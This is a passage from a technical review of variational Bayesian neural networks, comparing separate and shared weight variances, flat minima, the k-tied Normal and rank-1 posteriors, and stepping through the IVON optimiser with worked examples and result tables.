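With separate variances, the best of the three minima is the one with curvatures 100 and 1. Separate variances therefore favour minima in which a few weights are sharp and the rest hardly matter. With a shared variance, whether learned or fixed, only the total curvature matters, so the best minimum is the one with curvatures 30 and 30, which has the lowest total.

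A small increase in H_i always raises the penalty by ½λ times the variance of that weight. A sharp weight with its own variance has little noise, so making it sharper adds little to the penalty. At the (100, 1) minimum with separate variances, lowering the sharp weight's curvature from 100 to 99 reduces the penalty by 0.005, while lowering the other weight's curvature from 1 to 0 reduces it by 0.35. With a learned shared variance, either change reduces the penalty by 0.01.

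At a given minimum, separate variances never give a higher variational loss than a learned shared variance, because the logarithm is concave. The two losses are equal if all the curvatures are equal, and nearly equal if every λH_i is small compared with s. Separate variances therefore reduce the loss substantially only if the data constrain some weights much more tightly than others.

### Flat minima

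A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) traces the hypothesis that flat minima generalise better to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997, and describes the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures, as a widely used measure of flatness. *Rethinking Sharpness-Aware Minimization as Variational Inference* (2022) points out that the original argument was about description length. Weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely, so Hinton and van Camp's sender needs fewer bits to transmit them.

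*Rethinking Sharpness-Aware Minimization* also illustrates the effect with a loss that has one sharp and one wide minimum. Averaging the loss over q smooths out the sharp minimum, so training converges to the wide one from a larger region.

The three penalties define flatness differently. A fixed variance penalises exactly the trace. *G-TRACER* (2023) also treats this case, with one global number setting the variance of the noise over which the loss is averaged. For a full covariance matrix, *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) identifies flatness with a log-determinant penalty and notes that the largest curvature alone does not capture flatness.

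A high trace need not mean a high penalty. By the measure for separate variances, the (100, 1) minimum, whose total curvature is 101, is as flat as one with curvatures of 13.2 and 13.2, whose total is 26.4. This agrees with *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017), which bounds the information in the weights by an expression that grows with the logarithm of total curvature. Flat minima therefore contain little information, but a minimum that contains little information need not be flat, so a sharp minimum can still generalise well.

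Ordinary optimisers show a similar contrast without a distribution over the weights. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, studied models with more weights than they need, trained with label noise. Among solutions that fit the data, SGD minimises the sum of the curvatures, while Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, minimises the sum of their square roots. That sum is 11 for curvatures of 100 and 1, and 14.2 for 50.5 and 50.5, so Adam would also favour the uneven minimum. In sparse linear regression, with models built from products of weights, Adam found sparser solutions that generalised better. This supports the link between separate scales and uneven curvature, although a bias towards uneven curvature should help on sparse problems in particular.

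### Dependence on weight coordinates

A valley in the loss might have a curvature of 100 across it and 1 along it. If these directions line up with the two weights, the weights have curvatures of 100 and 1. If the valley runs diagonally, at 45 degrees, each weight has a curvature of 50.5, and the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian hold the rest of the information. The first two rows of the table can therefore describe the same valley in different coordinates.

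Rotating the valley raises the penalty for separate variances from 2.65 to 3.94. The shared penalties do not change, because rotation preserves the sum of the curvatures. A full covariance matrix gives a penalty of 2.65 before and after the rotation, so the preference for uneven curvatures comes partly from the assumption that the weights are independent.

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* gives the general rule for a Gaussian posterior. The mean-field precision of each weight is a weighted average of the precisions along the posterior's principal directions, and the directions closest to the weight's axis count most. In the diagonal valley, the mean-field approximation gives each weight a precision of (101 + 2)/2 = 51.5, or a variance of 0.019. Its variance under the exact posterior is 0.255, about 13 times as large.

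Rescaling has the opposite effect. Suppose the network stores v = 10w₁ in place of the sharp weight w₁ and divides v by 10 when using it. The function is the same, but the curvature falls from 100 to 1 and the total from 101 to 2. If the prior is rescaled with the weight, the penalty for separate variances is still 2.65, because λH_i/s is unchanged. The penalty for a learned shared variance drops from 3.94 to 2.71, so one variance can do almost as well as two when the weights are suitably scaled.

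Such rescaling is possible in real networks. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* notes more generally that a change of coordinates can alter a Hessian measure of flatness without altering the function. The KL divergence stays the same if the prior and q both change with the coordinates, but a q that had one variance for all weights no longer does after the rescaling.

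Measured flatness also depends on the choice of scale. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) compares SGD and Adam on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. After 15 epochs of one run, SGD had reached 76.6% accuracy and Adam 76.3%. The SGD solution was flatter in ordinary coordinates, with a sharpness of 781 against 1,157 for Adam. The Adam solution was flatter under a measure that rescales directions by the Fisher information, a substitute for curvature built from squared gradients, with a sharpness of about 235,000 against 363,000 for SGD.

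### What one global number can change

As before, cooling multiplies every variance by the temperature T, while a larger data weight λ acts only through the term λH_i. With s = 1, the best separate variances are:

| Curvature | Standard (λ = 1) | Cold (T = 0.1) | Tempered (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.00099 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.091 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Cooling keeps the ratios between the variances the same, but tempering increases the ratios. It shrinks the variances of weights that the data constrain and leaves the variances of unused weights at their prior values.

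For curvatures of 100 and 1, the best shared variance is 0.019. To reach the separate optimum, the weight with curvature 100 would need about half the shared variance, and the other weight would need about 26 times the shared variance. Adjusting the temperature or λ can't produce this difference, because either change leaves both weights with the same variance.

T and λ also affect which minimum is preferred. With separate variances and the standard setting, the (50.5, 50.5) minimum must have an average loss at least 1.29 lower than the (100, 1) minimum to be preferred. A gap of 0.13 is enough at T = 0.1, and 0.16 is enough at λ = 10. Narrowing q in either way therefore weakens the preference for flat minima relative to the fit.

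### Where the approximation fails

The quadratic approximation can fail badly if the noise is large enough to reach a second minimum. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) discusses the loss (w² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and +1, each with a curvature of 8. Averaging over noise of variance σ² moves the minima to ±√(1 − 3σ²) and lowers their curvature to 8 − 24σ², so the two minima merge when σ² reaches 1/3.

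With a standard normal prior added to this example, the variance formula works at λ = 10 but not at λ = 1. At λ = 10, the exact optimum near each minimum has a variance of 0.0134, close to the 0.0123 that the formula gives at w = 1. At λ = 1, the formula gives 0.11, but no optimum exists near either minimum. The best q has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.44, so it covers both minima and the hump between them.

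The curvature at the top of the hump is −4, so the formula gives a negative variance. Unlu and Aitchison show that when λH_i falls below −s, the approximate objective keeps improving as the variance grows without bound. They avoid this by replacing the Hessian with the Fisher information, which is never negative.

Early in training, the means are still moving and the variances may be far from their best values. In Unlu and Aitchison's experiments, each log standard deviation started 3 below the prior's. Adam, with a learning rate of 0.0001, could move it by at most about 0.04 per epoch, or 4 in 100 epochs, so a variance that should have returned to the prior's value had barely enough time to do so. Raising the learning rate for the variances in Bayes by Backprop-style training improved the ELBO, which is the variational objective, but made test accuracy and likelihood worse.

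For trained networks, Pitas checked the approximation by plotting the loss along random lines through a minimum. The loss was close to quadratic over the distances where q has most of its mass. But a random line in a space of several hundred thousand weights gives little information about the few sharpest directions, where the approximation matters most.

### Separate and shared variances in trained networks

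Pitas also made the most direct comparison of separate and shared variances at a single minimum. He used PAC-Bayes bounds, which put a guaranteed upper limit on the test error of a network with random weights. The limit rises with the network's training error and with the KL divergence from q to the prior. Pitas kept the means of a trained network fixed and changed only the variances, so differences in the bound come from the flatness of that minimum rather than from a move to another.

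On MNIST digits, learning a variance for each weight by gradient descent gave almost no improvement over a single shared variance. Centring the prior on the network's initial weights instead of zero made a much larger difference. Calculating the variances from the curvature of the loss instead of learning them improved the bound by 5–10%, so part of the benefit had been lost to poor optimisation. Allowing correlations among the weights of each neuron tightened the bounds by a further 4–8% at moderate levels of training error, as expected if some valleys in the loss run diagonally to the weight axes. On CIFAR-10, all the bounds were too loose to guarantee anything.

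These results suggest that separate variances save something at a fixed minimum, though not much in small, fully connected networks. They do not show whether training with separate variances would lead to a different minimum.

Unlu and Aitchison trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on the quadratic objective itself, with Fisher information as the curvature. They compared this with training that sampled the weights from the same kind of mean-field q, and with ordinary training with weight decay.

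| Dataset and method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, quadratic objective | 92.4% | 0.23 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-10, sampled weights | 90.2% | 0.35 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 90.8% | 0.43 | 0.058 |
| CIFAR-100, quadratic objective | 71.4% | 1.00 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-100, sampled weights | 67.3% | 1.49 | 0.026 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary training | 67.5% | 1.61 | 0.159 |

The approximation is evidently good enough to train on, although an epoch took 115 seconds, compared with 43 for sampling. The results are the best test results over several data weights, which favours the methods that depend on a data weight. The experiment also has no shared-variance version, so we cannot tell from it how much the separate variances contributed.

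### Flatness from unstable steps

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether noise with a fixed, shared variance leads to flatter minima. Their explanation starts from the edge of stability. Gradient descent with learning rate η lowers a quadratic loss only if the largest curvature is below 2/η. In deep networks, the largest curvature tends to rise to about this value during training and then stay near it, because steps in sharper regions are unstable.

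Weight noise lowers the threshold. For one weight with slope g, noise variance σ² and N draws of the noise per step, their analysis implies that the expected loss falls if the curvature h satisfies

h + h³σ²/(N g²) < 2/η

With η = 0.1, the limit without noise is 20. With g = 1 and one draw of noise of variance 0.01, it is 10. Averaging over ten draws raises it to 15.9.

On CIFAR-10, training with noise led to a lower maximum curvature and a higher test accuracy than plain gradient descent for a fully connected network, a convolutional ResNet-20 and a vision transformer. Larger variances gave flatter solutions, as expected from the fixed-variance penalty. Fewer draws per step also gave flatter solutions, but this effect cannot come from the penalty because the variational objective does not depend on the number of draws. At least part of the flatness therefore comes from the instability of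 the steps.

Ghosh and colleagues measured the curvature for IVON, which learns separate variances, after rescaling each weight by the optimiser's own step size. The curvature was lower than with Adam, and it rose when they reduced the temperature. But the rescaling hides whether IVON's solutions include a few very sharp weights, which is what would distinguish separate from shared variances. They also found that IVON reached better values of the objective with larger learning rates and smaller batches, and concluded that minimising the objective does not by itself guarantee a flat minimum.

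In a smaller study, *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs*, Abdennadher and Garner (2026) used IVON and Adam to train spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, to recognise spoken words. Plots of the loss along lines in weight space were smoother with IVON, and accuracy on the harder dataset was 79.9%, compared with 77.0% for Adam. However, the IVON runs used batches of 16 or 32 examples and no dropout, while the Adam runs used batches of 128 with dropout, so the variances may not be the only cause of these differences.

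### Variational networks without a KL term

If the optimiser can produce flatness on its own, it might also keep the variances above zero. Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) removed the KL term in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* and trained q only to minimise the expected loss. All the variances could then shrink to zero. But in a network with more weights than the data can determine, many distributions reach zero loss, and the starting point influences which one gradient descent finds. This is an example of implicit regularisation, a preference that comes from the training procedure rather than a term in the objective.

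For linear regression with more weights than examples, Wenger and colleagues prove that gradient descent starting from the prior ends at the zero-loss q closest to that prior in 2-Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other and, unlike the KL divergence, stays finite when a variance reaches zero. They prove a similar result for classifying two linearly separable classes. In both cases, uncertainty disappears on the training data and remains in directions the data do not constrain.

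This requires a q that can represent correlations. Suppose a model has two weights with standard normal priors, and its only training example determines their sum. The loss has positive curvature in each weight, so if q treats the weights as independent and there is no KL term, their variances shrink to zero, whether separate or shared. With a full-rank version of Wenger and colleagues' covariance, each weight keeps a variance of 0.5 and the two become perfectly anticorrelated. Their sum then has zero variance, while their difference keeps its prior variance of 2. The proofs cover only parametrisations in which the covariance is a trainable matrix times its transpose. The effect of gradient descent with other parametrisations is an open problem.

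In their image classifiers, only the input and output layers had distributions over the weights. Memory use rose by as little as about 10%, and one draw of the weights per step was enough when the learning rate was suitably small. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the method was among the best calibrated, along with temperature scaling and ensembles of separately trained networks. On heavily corrupted images, it had better NLL and ECE than the ensembles, but the ensembles made fewer errors.

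Useful uncertainty therefore does not require a KL term, but it still depends on an initial distribution, which acts as a prior. Temperature scaling, which uses no such distribution, did consistently well on the corrupted images too.

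## The k-tied Normal: how many separate variances a layer uses

Even when the data constrain some weights much more tightly than others, the best variances might follow a simple pattern that can be described with far fewer numbers than the layer has weights. Swiatkowski, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The k-tied Normal Distribution* by training ordinary mean-field networks and looking for a pattern in the learned standard deviations.

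A layer with m inputs and n outputs has mn weights, and their standard deviations form a matrix with one row per input and one column per output. In the simplest pattern, each input and each output has one number, and a weight's standard deviation is the product of its input's and output's numbers. If the inputs have the numbers 1 and 2 and the outputs 0.1 and 0.3, the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.3 in the first row and 0.2 and 0.6 in the second. Such a matrix has one factor, or rank 1. With two factors, each standard deviation is the sum of two such products. A matrix with no pattern needs as many factors as the smaller of m and n.

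### The pattern in trained networks

Swiatkowski and colleagues trained four networks: a fully connected network on MNIST digits, LeNet (a small convolutional network) on CIFAR-100, an LSTM (a network that reads text one word at a time) on IMDB film reviews, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Once the ELBO had converged, they applied a singular value decomposition to each matrix. This gives the best approximation with one factor, two factors and so on, and the share of the matrix's sum of squares that each factor explains.

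One factor explained most of each matrix of standard deviations, and a second explained nearly all of the rest. The means had no such structure. In the ResNet-18, the pattern also held for convolutional layers and was clearest in the last ones, which have the most weights.

Part of the contrast with the means arises simply because standard deviations are all positive, while means scatter around zero. Suppose the standard deviations in a 1,000 by 1,000 layer average 0.1 and differ from that average at random by about 0.01. One factor would then explain 99% of the sum of squares, even though the differences have no pattern. A second factor would explain only about 0.4% of the remainder. The second factor's success is therefore better evidence of a real pattern than the large share explained by the first.

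### Replacing the learned values

Swiatkowski and colleagues then replaced the standard deviations with their approximations, kept the means unchanged and tested the networks again. They set any negative approximations to zero. Each cell gives accuracy and test NLL.

| Network | All learned values | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.6%, 0.100 | 93.6%, 0.677 | 97.6%, 0.107 |
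| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 42.1%, 2.23 | 41.7%, 2.30 | 42.2%, 2.24 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 80.1%, 0.493 | 80.0%, 0.491 | 80.1%, 0.494 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.5%, 0.495 | 81.7%, 0.658 | 83.2%, 0.503 |

Two factors preserved the predictions of all four networks almost completely, and adding a third changed little. Two factors also nearly preserved calibration in the ResNet-18, the only network for which the paper reports it. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.048 with all the learned values, 0.164 with one factor and 0.054 with two.

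Most of the useful information in these variances therefore relates to a layer's inputs and outputs rather than to individual weights. Blundell and colleagues pruned weights by their signal-to-noise ratio, |μ|/σ. If σ is close to a simple combination of values shared across each row and column, then anything in this ratio that is specific to one weight comes mainly from its mean, μ.

### Training with tied standard deviations

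The k-tied Normal builds the pattern into q from the start. It is a mean-field Gaussian in which the standard deviation of the weight from input i to output j is

σ_ij = u_i1 v_j1 + … + u_ik v_jk

or UVᵀ in matrix form, where U has m rows, V has n rows and both have k columns. Training adjusts the logarithms of the entries, which keeps every σ positive. The layer needs k(m + n) numbers for its standard deviations instead of mn. For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer with k = 2, that is 4,000 instead of 1,000,000. The layer still has a million means, so tying can at most halve the total. In the ResNet-18, a two-factor approximation cut the count from 9.8 million to 4.9 million.

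Louizos and Welling (2016) used the k = 1 case earlier, in *Structured and Efficient Variational Deep Learning with Matrix Gaussian Posteriors*. They gave each row and each column of a weight matrix its own variance, and multiplied the two to get each weight's variance. They expected this to make uncertainty easier to learn, because there are fewer parameters and the weights share information. Swiatkowski and colleagues prove that no matrix Gaussian can represent the k-tied Normal when k is 2 or more.

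They trained the three smaller networks with tied standard deviations, again reporting accuracy and test NLL:

| Network | Separate | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 96.8%, 0.133 | 96.1%, 0.155 | 96.8%, 0.129 | 96.9%, 0.120 |
| LeNet | 43.9%, 2.16 | 45.5%, 2.12 | 44.3%, 2.15 | 44.3%, 2.13 |
| LSTM | 79.5%, 0.478 | 77.6%, 0.512 | 78.2%, 0.484 | 78.8%, 0.491 |

The paper concludes that two or more factors perform as well as separate variances. That conclusion is fair for the first two networks, but the LSTM lost 1.3 points of accuracy with k = 2, several times the standard error. The standard errors measure variation across 100 draws of the weights, not across repeated training runs, so a small difference in either direction may be due to chance. With k = 1, the fully connected network's performance fell much less than it did when one factor replaced the standard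 deviations after training. The means can evidently adapt to a coarser pattern of noise if they are trained with it.

Tying also makes the gradients less noisy. Each entry of U affects a whole row of standard deviations, so its gradient adds up evidence from every weight in that row. If n weights all push it the same way, the signal grows n-fold, while independent noise grows only by √n. Swiatkowski and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio for the gradients (their mean square divided by their variance) in the second layer of the fully connected network:

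| Training step | Ratio, separate | Ratio, k = 2 | Negative ELBO, separate | Negative ELBO, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 7,500 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| 5,000 | 4.5 | 140 | 26.5 | 14.0 |
| 9,000 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 15.4 | 1.8 |

The gain is very large early in training and nearly gone by step 9,000, probably because the weights in a row no longer need similar adjustments once their standard deviations approach their best values. By then the tied network had a much better ELBO. Tying also made the LSTM converge faster, but it barely sped up LeNet, perhaps because only LeNet's two dense layers had tied values. The advantage is only in speed, since after about 300 epochs the fully connected network had a slightly better ELBO with separate variances than with k = 2. In a small two-layer network, a training step took 6.1 milliseconds with k = 2, 7.2 with separate variances and 2.0 with no distribution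 over the weights.

### Why two factors might be enough

Swiatkowski and colleagues report the pattern as an experimental finding and do not derive it. It probably arises from the curvature of a linear layer, though this is an inference. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi et al., 2025) works through the algebra for the Gauss–Newton and Fisher matrices, two standard substitutes for the Hessian. In both, each example contributes a_i² g_j² to the curvature of the weight from input i to output j, where a_i is the input's value and g_j is a gradient backpropagated to that output. The exact curvature is a sum of these products. KFAC, a widely used approximation, replaces the sum with a single product of an input term and an output term.

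If that approximation is good, the best standard deviations also nearly factorise. For example, two inputs might have average squares of 1 and 4, and two outputs might have average squared gradients of 1 and 4. The curvatures are then 1 and 4 in the first row and 4 and 16 in the second. With a data weight of 1 and a negligible prior precision, the optimal-variance formula gives standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 in the first row and 0.5 and 0.25 in the second, which one factor reproduces exactly. With a prior precision of 1, they become 0.71 and 0.45 in the first row and 0.45 and 0.24 in the second. The first row is now 1.58 times the second in one column and 1.84 times in the other, so one factor fits closely but not exactly.

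Overpruning, in which the network stops using some units and their incoming weights return to the prior, could explain a second factor. The incoming weights of such a unit all have the same standard deviation, so the unit's column in the matrix of standard deviations is constant. If the columns of the active units are all multiples of one pattern, the matrix has exactly two factors. Some of the simplicity might then result from underfitting, and a network that used all its units might need more factors or fewer. The published results do not distinguish this explanation from the first.

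Some optimisers use a similar approximation on a larger scale. Adam stores a running average of the squared gradient for every weight and uses it to set that weight's step size. *Adafactor* (2018) stores only the row sums and column sums of those averages and estimates each entry as its row sum times its column sum, divided by the total. The curvatures above have row and column sums of 5 and 20 and a total of 25, so this formula recovers 1, 4, 4 and 16 exactly.

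Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025), in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, tested the same shortcut on a language model with 162 million parameters. Adam reached a validation loss of 2.982, compared with 3.006 for Signum, which uses only the sign of each update. Similar gains appeared in two other pairs of optimisers, and they persisted when a one-factor approximation replaced the separate estimates. Differences in scale therefore mattered, but one number per row and one per column captured them. This supports tied variances only indirectly, because a badly chosen variance directly affects the predictions, while later training steps can correct a badly chosen step size.

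### Limits of the result

The four networks were small even by 2020 standards, and no direct replication on a large recent model appears to exist. The ResNet-18 also reached only 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well below the 90.8% that Unlu and Aitchison obtained with ordinary training of the same architecture.

Details of its training could have exaggerated the pattern. The standard deviations all started close to one tiny value, so a network that had hardly trained them would also have looked simple. But Swiatkowski and colleagues found that the values kept changing long after the KL term had reached full strength. The code also capped every standard deviation at 0.2, while the prior's was 1, so standard deviations that would otherwise have returned to the prior's value may have clustered at the cap. A second run provides evidence against the cap as the main cause. It used a narrower prior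 in each layer, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 in the largest layers. Its accuracy was 79.0% with all the learned values, 57.0% with one factor and 78.8% with two.

Variances can differ widely even when the matrix of standard deviations has low rank. If the row numbers and the column numbers of a one-factor matrix each range from 1 to 10, the standard deviations differ by a factor of up to 100 and the variances by up to 10,000. A single shared variance requires all the row numbers to be equal and all the column numbers to be equal. The experiments did not test that case, but using one factor hurt the fully connected network and the ResNet-18, which shows that even separate row and column numbers can be too coarse when the means are fixed.

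### Sharing the noise itself

In the k-tied Normal, weights share the parameters that set their variances, but each weight still gets its own random draw. Rank-1 Bayesian networks, which Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, share the draws as well. Each weight is w_ij r_i s_j, where w_ij is an ordinary trained value and only r and s have distributions. A 1,000 by 1,000 layer then needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. All the weights attached to one unit are scaled by the same random factor, so q is no longer mean-field.

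Multiplying the weights by r and s is equivalent to rescaling the layer's inputs and outputs. Every example can therefore have its own draw at little cost, even in convolutional layers, where the local reparameterization trick fails. Dusenberry and colleagues also gave r and s a mixture of four distributions, so one set of ordinary weights serves four networks. They compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with a wide 28-layer ResNet:

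| Method | Parameters | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | ECE, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.5 million | 96.0% | 0.159 | 0.023 | 0.153 |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 73 million | 94.7% | 0.214 | 0.029 | 0.181 |
| BatchEnsemble | 36.6 million | 96.2% | 0.143 | 0.020 | 0.129 |
| Rank-1, Gaussian | 36.6 million | 96.3% | 0.128 | 0.008 | 0.080 |
| Four separate networks | 146 million | 96.6% | 0.114 | 0.010 | 0.087 |

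BatchEnsemble has several sets of r and s but no noise in them, so its results help to separate the effect of the mixture from that of the noise. Accuracy hardly differs between BatchEnsemble and the rank-1 network, but the noise more than halves ECE. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the rank-1 network had an ECE of 0.017, compared with 0.039 for ordinary training and 0.053 for BatchEnsemble. The mean-field network underfitted despite an extensive search over its settings. Dusenberry and colleagues suspect that noisy weights and the pull of a prior on every weight caused this. The mean-field network also lacked a mixture and shared draws, so its poor result cannot be attributed to separate variances alone.

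The k-tied Normal's advantage over mean-field networks did not hold on every task in a recent comparison. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) tested both methods alongside its own, which writes the weight matrix itself as ABᵀ and puts a mean-field Gaussian on the entries of A and B. The tasks were predicting deaths in intensive care (MIMIC-III), forecasting air pollution in Beijing and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). The detection score is the chance that an out-of-distribution input gets a higher uncertainty than an in-distribution one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

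| Task and measure | Mean-field | Rank-1 | ABᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, NLL | 0.401 | 0.317 | 0.433 |
| Intensive care, detection | 0.770 | 0.705 | 0.802 |
| Air pollution, ECE | 0.111 | 0.307 | 0.114 |
| Air pollution, detection | 0.492 | 0.580 | 0.710 |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 75.2% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| Film reviews, NLL | 0.552 | 0.507 | 0.527 |

Separate variances gave far better calibration than rank-1 noise on the pollution data, while rank-1 noise gave the better likelihood on the other two tasks. The ABᵀ network had the highest detection scores of the three, although the intensive-care scores vary too much between runs to give a certain ranking. Its results are weak evidence about variances in particular, because the factorisation also restricts the means. In Swiatkowski and colleagues' networks, the variances had a low-rank pattern but the means did not.

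## IVON: variances computed from curvature

Bayes by Backprop and the k-tied Normal both learn standard deviations by taking gradient steps on them. IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) instead keeps a running estimate h of each weight's curvature and computes the variance from it:

σ² = 1/(λ(h + δ))

IVON's variance is the optimal variance, 1/(λH + s), with the estimate h in place of the true curvature H and the prior precision s written as λδ. Shen and colleagues set δ directly because it acts as ordinary weight decay on the means. The estimate h also sets the step size for the mean, so a weight with high curvature gets little noise and small updates.

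### Natural gradients

Ordinary gradient descent treats a shift of 0.01 in a mean as the same distance for every weight. But this shift barely changes a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, while it moves one with a standard deviation of 0.001 by ten standard deviations. Natural-gradient descent measures distance by how much q changes, so it divides each gradient by the Fisher information of q, a measure of how sensitive q is to the parameter. For the mean of a Gaussian, the Fisher information is 1/σ², so the natural gradient is the ordinary gradient times σ².

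The ordinary gradient of the variational objective for μ is λ(g + δμ), where g is the gradient of the average loss. Multiplying it by σ² cancels λ and leaves

(g + δμ)/(h + δ)

This is a Newton step, which divides the slope by the curvature to move towards the minimum of a quadratic.

The rule for the variance is simplest when written for the precision, 1/σ². Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction*, derive it from a general recipe for natural-gradient updates called the Bayesian learning rule. With a step size r between 0 and 1,

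new precision = (1 − r) × old precision + r × (λH + s)

where H is the curvature averaged over q. Each step closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the precision and its best value. If the precision is 100 and the best value is 21, a step with r = 0.1 brings it to 92.1.

### From VON to IVON

Khan and colleagues introduced Variational Online Newton (VON) in 2018. VON follows this rule using second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of computation in a deep network and can be negative. In 2019, Osawa and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers with VOGN, a variant that replaces the second derivative with a Gauss–Newton estimate, the average of the squared gradients of individual examples.

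The squares of per-example gradients are never negative, but computing them requires each example's gradient, and standard software returns only the minibatch average. For example, gradients of +1 and −1 average to 0, although the average of their squares is 1. Computing a gradient for every example roughly doubled training time in Osawa and colleagues' experiments. In Shen and colleagues' test on a small ResNet-20, VOGN took 0.68 hours, compared with 0.38 for both IVON and AdamW, a common version of Adam with separate weight decay.

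VOGN also adds a damping constant γ to h + δ to stabilise training. The variance is then 1/(λ(h + δ + γ)), so with λ = 50,000, a γ of 0.001 adds 50 to the precision of every weight. The variational objective has no such term, so damping makes q narrower than the objective alone would.

IVON adapts a 2020 method by Lin, Schmidt and Khan that estimates curvature from the ordinary minibatch gradient, so it does not need the separate gradients. The method also keeps the variance positive without the damping.

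### The algorithm

Each mean starts at the value that an ordinary network would give the weight, every h starts at the same constant h₀, and λ is normally N. A training step then has eight parts:

1. Draw the weights w = μ + σε, with a standard normal ε for each weight.
2. Compute ĝ, the gradient of the average minibatch loss at w.
3. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝ(w − μ)/σ².
4. Update the running gradient: g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ.
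5. Update the running curvature: h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ).
6. Divide g by 1 − β₁ᵗ, where t is the number of steps so far, to correct for its start at zero.
7. Update the mean: μ ← μ − α(g + δμ)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate and g is the corrected value.
8. Set σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

The estimate in part 3 works because curvature makes the gradient change with distance from the mean. For a quadratic loss in one weight, the gradient at w is the slope at the mean plus H(w − μ). When this gradient is multiplied by (w − μ)/σ², the slope term averages to zero over many draws and the other term averages to H. The method needs no second derivatives, so it also works for ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero.

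A single ĥ can be negative even when the true curvature is positive. Suppose h = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and β₂ = 0.9, and one draw gives ĥ = −1.5. A plain running average would lower h to −0.06, making the variance negative. The last term in part 5 adds 0.116, so h becomes 0.056. The full update multiplies h + δ by 1 + x + x²/2, where x is the change the plain average would make, divided by the current h + δ. This factor is never below ½, so a positive h + δ stays positive and can at most halve in one step.

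Part 7 resembles Adam's update, but Adam divides by the square root of its running average because it averages squared gradients. IVON's h already estimates curvature, so it needs no square root. For transformers, Shen and colleagues also limit the size of each entry of part 7's scaled gradient, usually to 0.001.

The choice of curvature estimate has a large effect on accuracy and calibration. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, Shen and colleagues got 92.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.009 with IVON's estimate (part 3), and 92.4% and 0.008 by squaring each example's gradient separately. Squaring the minibatch gradient, which takes as little compute as IVON's estimate, gave only 88.8% and 0.070.

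### One step beside Bayes by Backprop

IVON and Bayes by Backprop can fit the same mean-field Gaussian with the same variational objective. They even get their information about the variance from the same random quantity. The data's contribution to the gradient for σ in Bayes by Backprop is λĝε, and IVON's ĥ is ĝε/σ. The methods differ in how they use this quantity, and in the options they leave open:

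| | Bayes by Backprop | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| Step for the mean | Learning rate × gradient | Learning rate × gradient/(h + δ) |
| Update for the variance | Gradient step on ρ | Running average of curvature estimates |
| Prior | Any density one can evaluate, such as a mixture of two Gaussians | Zero-mean Gaussian, set through δ |
| Initial variance | Set through ρ | Set through h₀ |

IVON can be applied to the single-weight example used for Bayes by Backprop, with μ = 0.5, σ = 0.1, a standard normal prior, and a likelihood that peaks at 0.4 with a precision of 20. With λ = 20, the true curvature is 1, δ is 0.05 and h starts at 4.95. The draw ε = 1 gives w = 0.6, ĝ = 0.2 and ĥ = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.9, h falls to 4.66, μ falls to 0.495 and σ rises to 0.103. From the same draw, Bayes by Backprop moved μ to 0.454 and σ to 0.1005. Both methods lower μ and raise σ,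 but the sizes of these changes aren't comparable because the learning rates are arbitrary.

In this example ĥ equals ε + ε². It has the correct average of 1, but it is negative for about a third of draws and exceeds 4.95 for about one in 25. A single draw is therefore no more reliable than in Bayes by Backprop, where about one in twenty moved σ the wrong way. IVON compensates by averaging ĥ over many steps. Shen and colleagues typically use β₂ = 0.99999, which averages over roughly the last 100,000.

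They also compared IVON directly with Bayes by Backprop by training a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with each. Both started from the same q, so the main difference was the update rule, although each had its own learning rate. The table includes dropout left on at test time, which gives a different random network for each prediction.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
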